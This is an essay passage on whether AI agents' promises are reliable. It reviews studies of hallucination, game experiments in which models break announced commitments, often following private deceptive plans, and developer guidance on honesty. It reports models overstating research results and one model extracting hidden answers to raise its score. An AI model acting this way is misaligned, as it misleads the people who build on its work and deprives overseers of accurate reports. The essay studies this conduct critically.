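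A model that can't answer a factual question can say that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate", which is a model's wrong answers as a share of all the questions it didn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

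So for every 100 questions that each model couldn't answer correctly, Astra would give about 59 wrong answers and Argon about four. The comparison is rough because the models ran at different effort settings. A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows more, since one that refused every question would score zero. But it does show that frequent guessing is avoidable in current models.

A model that doesn't know a fact can say so at once, but an agent may work for days before discovering that its method has failed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave two models a task of this kind, asking them to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.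 Overstatement is worse than an openly reported failure for someone relying on the work, because she may build on a method that barely helps.

All of these studies concern whether a model can do something or has already done it, which is different from an agent's forecast of what it will do. An agent might know that it can check 500 figures accurately and still be wrong about whether it will check them all once it finds a shortcut. Marušić's worry about treating one's own choices as something to forecast applies only to predictions about what one will do.

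Researchers have tested those predictions much less. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions. They did this better than other models trained on the same answers, but the method failed on more complex tasks. Even success on those tasks would fall far short of predicting whether an agent will abandon a job halfway.

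### Announcements in one-shot games

Game experiments come closer to measuring whether models keep their word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games played in groups of three to five. Each model read the rules and every player's public announcement, including one in its own name, and then chose its action in private. Each game lasted one round, and there was no penalty for deviating from the announcement beyond the effect on the model's payoff.

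Across all the games, the models deviated from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Shi and colleagues sort these deviations into four classes by comparing the result with what would have happened if everyone had done as announced. The rate for each class is how often the models deviated in that way when the game allowed it, so the rates don't add up to 100%.

| Class | The model | The group | Example | Rate |
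|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | Doesn't lose | Backing out of a costly task that another player has also volunteered for | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Loses | Paying less into a shared fund than announced | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Doesn't gain | Gains | Catching fewer fish than announced so that a shared lake survives | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Doesn't gain | Doesn't gain | Catching more fish than announced, so that the lake collapses | 19.3% |

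The models were about half as likely to exploit an opportunity when it would harm the group. Two models with the same overall rate of deviation may also differ greatly in how often they harm others.

However, the models in this experiment hadn't promised anything. Shi and colleagues wrote the announcements for them, so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that a model that departs from an assigned announcement would probably also depart from its own. That is doubtful, because people feel much less bound by statements someone else wrote for them. Shi and colleagues also told each model in the fishing game that its goal was to maximise its payout.

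The 56.6% can be compared with the rate for a player that ignores the announcements. A player choosing at random would deviate half the time in the three games with two actions and five times in six in the three games with six. Shi and colleagues also tested every possible set of announcements, so many of those assigned to the models were moves that no player trying to win would have chosen. We would therefore expect a model that treats its announcement as irrelevant to deviate often.

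The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations for awareness of breaking a promise. For most of the models, most deviations scored low because the reasoning either never mentioned the announcement or didn't acknowledge departing from it. Written reasoning may omit some of what influenced a choice, so the low scores don't prove that the models overlooked their promises. But they suggest that developers who look only for explicit plans to deceive would miss most of these cases.

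### Announcements that models make themselves

*When Agents Lie*, a second study by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), avoids the main weakness of the first. Three models played six games over ten rounds. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The researchers could therefore see whether a model already planned to do something else when it made the announcement.

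When models broke their word, they were usually following their private plan, and in the conditions with the most deception this was true over 90% of the time. These models resemble the bad-faith professor rather than the weak-willed one. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and deviate almost every time in another.

Some models also treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as "cheap talk", the game theory term for messages that don't directly affect payoffs or commit the sender to anything. Models that took announcements seriously could earn lower payoffs than those that didn't, and these gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Someone who connects agents from different companies can't assume that they all interpret "I will" the same way.

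*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) tested 18 models in simple two-player games. The models either sent a message about their action and then acted, or acted first and then described what they had done. The researchers varied whether a mismatch between message and action would benefit the model, and counted the mismatches. Models were generally more likely to misrepresent their actions when doing so would benefit them.

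### Broken for advantage or by mistake

None of these rates measures how often an unreliable but well-meaning promisor fails. Win-win and selfish deviations benefit the model, so they are closer to breaking a promise because a better offer came along. Altruistic deviations are closer to missing a speech to help an injured cyclist. Only some sabotaging deviations look like errors. In the fishing game, for example, models sometimes caught so many fish that the lake collapsed and everyone got nothing, apparently because they misjudged the limit. But a deviation that turns out badly can also be a failed gamble, since a player who has volunteered for a burdensome task may back out hoping that someone else will do it.

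The first study's design also filters out many random slips. Shi and colleagues asked each model five times in every scenario and counted only its most common answer, so a single accidental deviation would not show up in the results.

Errors and commitments broken for advantage call for different precautions. If an agent misreads one table in 10,000, a client can use that rate to predict future errors and pay for a check where the stakes justify it. She can't predict broken commitments this way, because they depend on what the agent stands to gain. An agent that kept every commitment in 4,000 tests might have had no reason to break one. To learn how it behaves when it has a reason, developers have to vary what it would gain by breaking a commitment, as in the signalling games, and check whether it does so more often.

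The runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden answers were neither accidental slips nor departures from anything it had announced. The model was trying to achieve a high score, and a client who received such work under a promise would have been let down by how the model pursued that goal. An accurate record would need to show both that these runs failed and why.

### What developers tell their models to do

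OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI reorganised it around five values in October 2026. The first is faithfulness to human intent, and another is honesty and transparency. OpenAI dropped much of the detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

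Earlier versions were more specific about doubt. The February 2025 version ranked answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Applied to commitments, this ranking would favour declining over making a hedged promise that fails. That seems right if the hedge leads someone to wait, but wrong if it leads her to arrange a backup she wouldn't otherwise have had.

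The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists standards of good professional work that Claude should follow, including doing what it says it will do and being honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is and any mistakes it made. Claude should also acknowledge uncertainty and avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has. If it can't see a way to do a task as specified, it may report that. If it declines part of a task, it shouldn't hand over a weaker result while pretending to have done its best.

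The constitution sets no success rate that Claude must reach before it says "I will", so it leaves open the question on which Beddor, Liberman and the evidentialists disagree. Its standards for reporting are much clearer and apply whichever view is right.

Both companies ask for honesty about uncertainty in their published guidance, but their models still fall short of it. Astra and Opus 5.5 gave wrong answers to at least half of the questions they couldn't answer correctly, and Sol and Fable 5 overstated their research results. A promisee should therefore give more weight to a model's record than to its developer's guidance.

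### Is a chatbot's "I will" a promise?

Some philosophers deny that a chatbot can perform speech acts such as promising. In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an assertion requires a speaker whom other people can sanction for getting things wrong, and that current language models don't meet this condition. The argument seems at least as strong for promises, since someone let down by a broken promise may demand an apology or compensation. A chatbot can print an apology, but it has no money for compensation and may keep no memory of the conversation.

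A user can still do much of what a promisee does. She can accept a chatbot's offer, release the chatbot from it or insist that it finish the job. Owens thinks people want this kind of authority from promises. But a defender of chatbot promises also has to show that a chatbot can have obligations and can intend to take them on.

Butlin and Viebahn also consider whether people can use AI systems to make assertions on their behalf. If people can use them to make promises too, a chatbot's "I will" may be a promise by the company that runs it, much as a shop can be bound by what its sales staff tell customers. Even if the chatbot isn't treated as a speaker, Scanlon's Principle F might similarly bind the company if it deliberately uses the chatbot to give customers assurance.

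A Canadian tribunal considered in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) whether an airline was liable for false information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after booking, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages. It based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, so it didn't have to decide whether anyone had made a promise.
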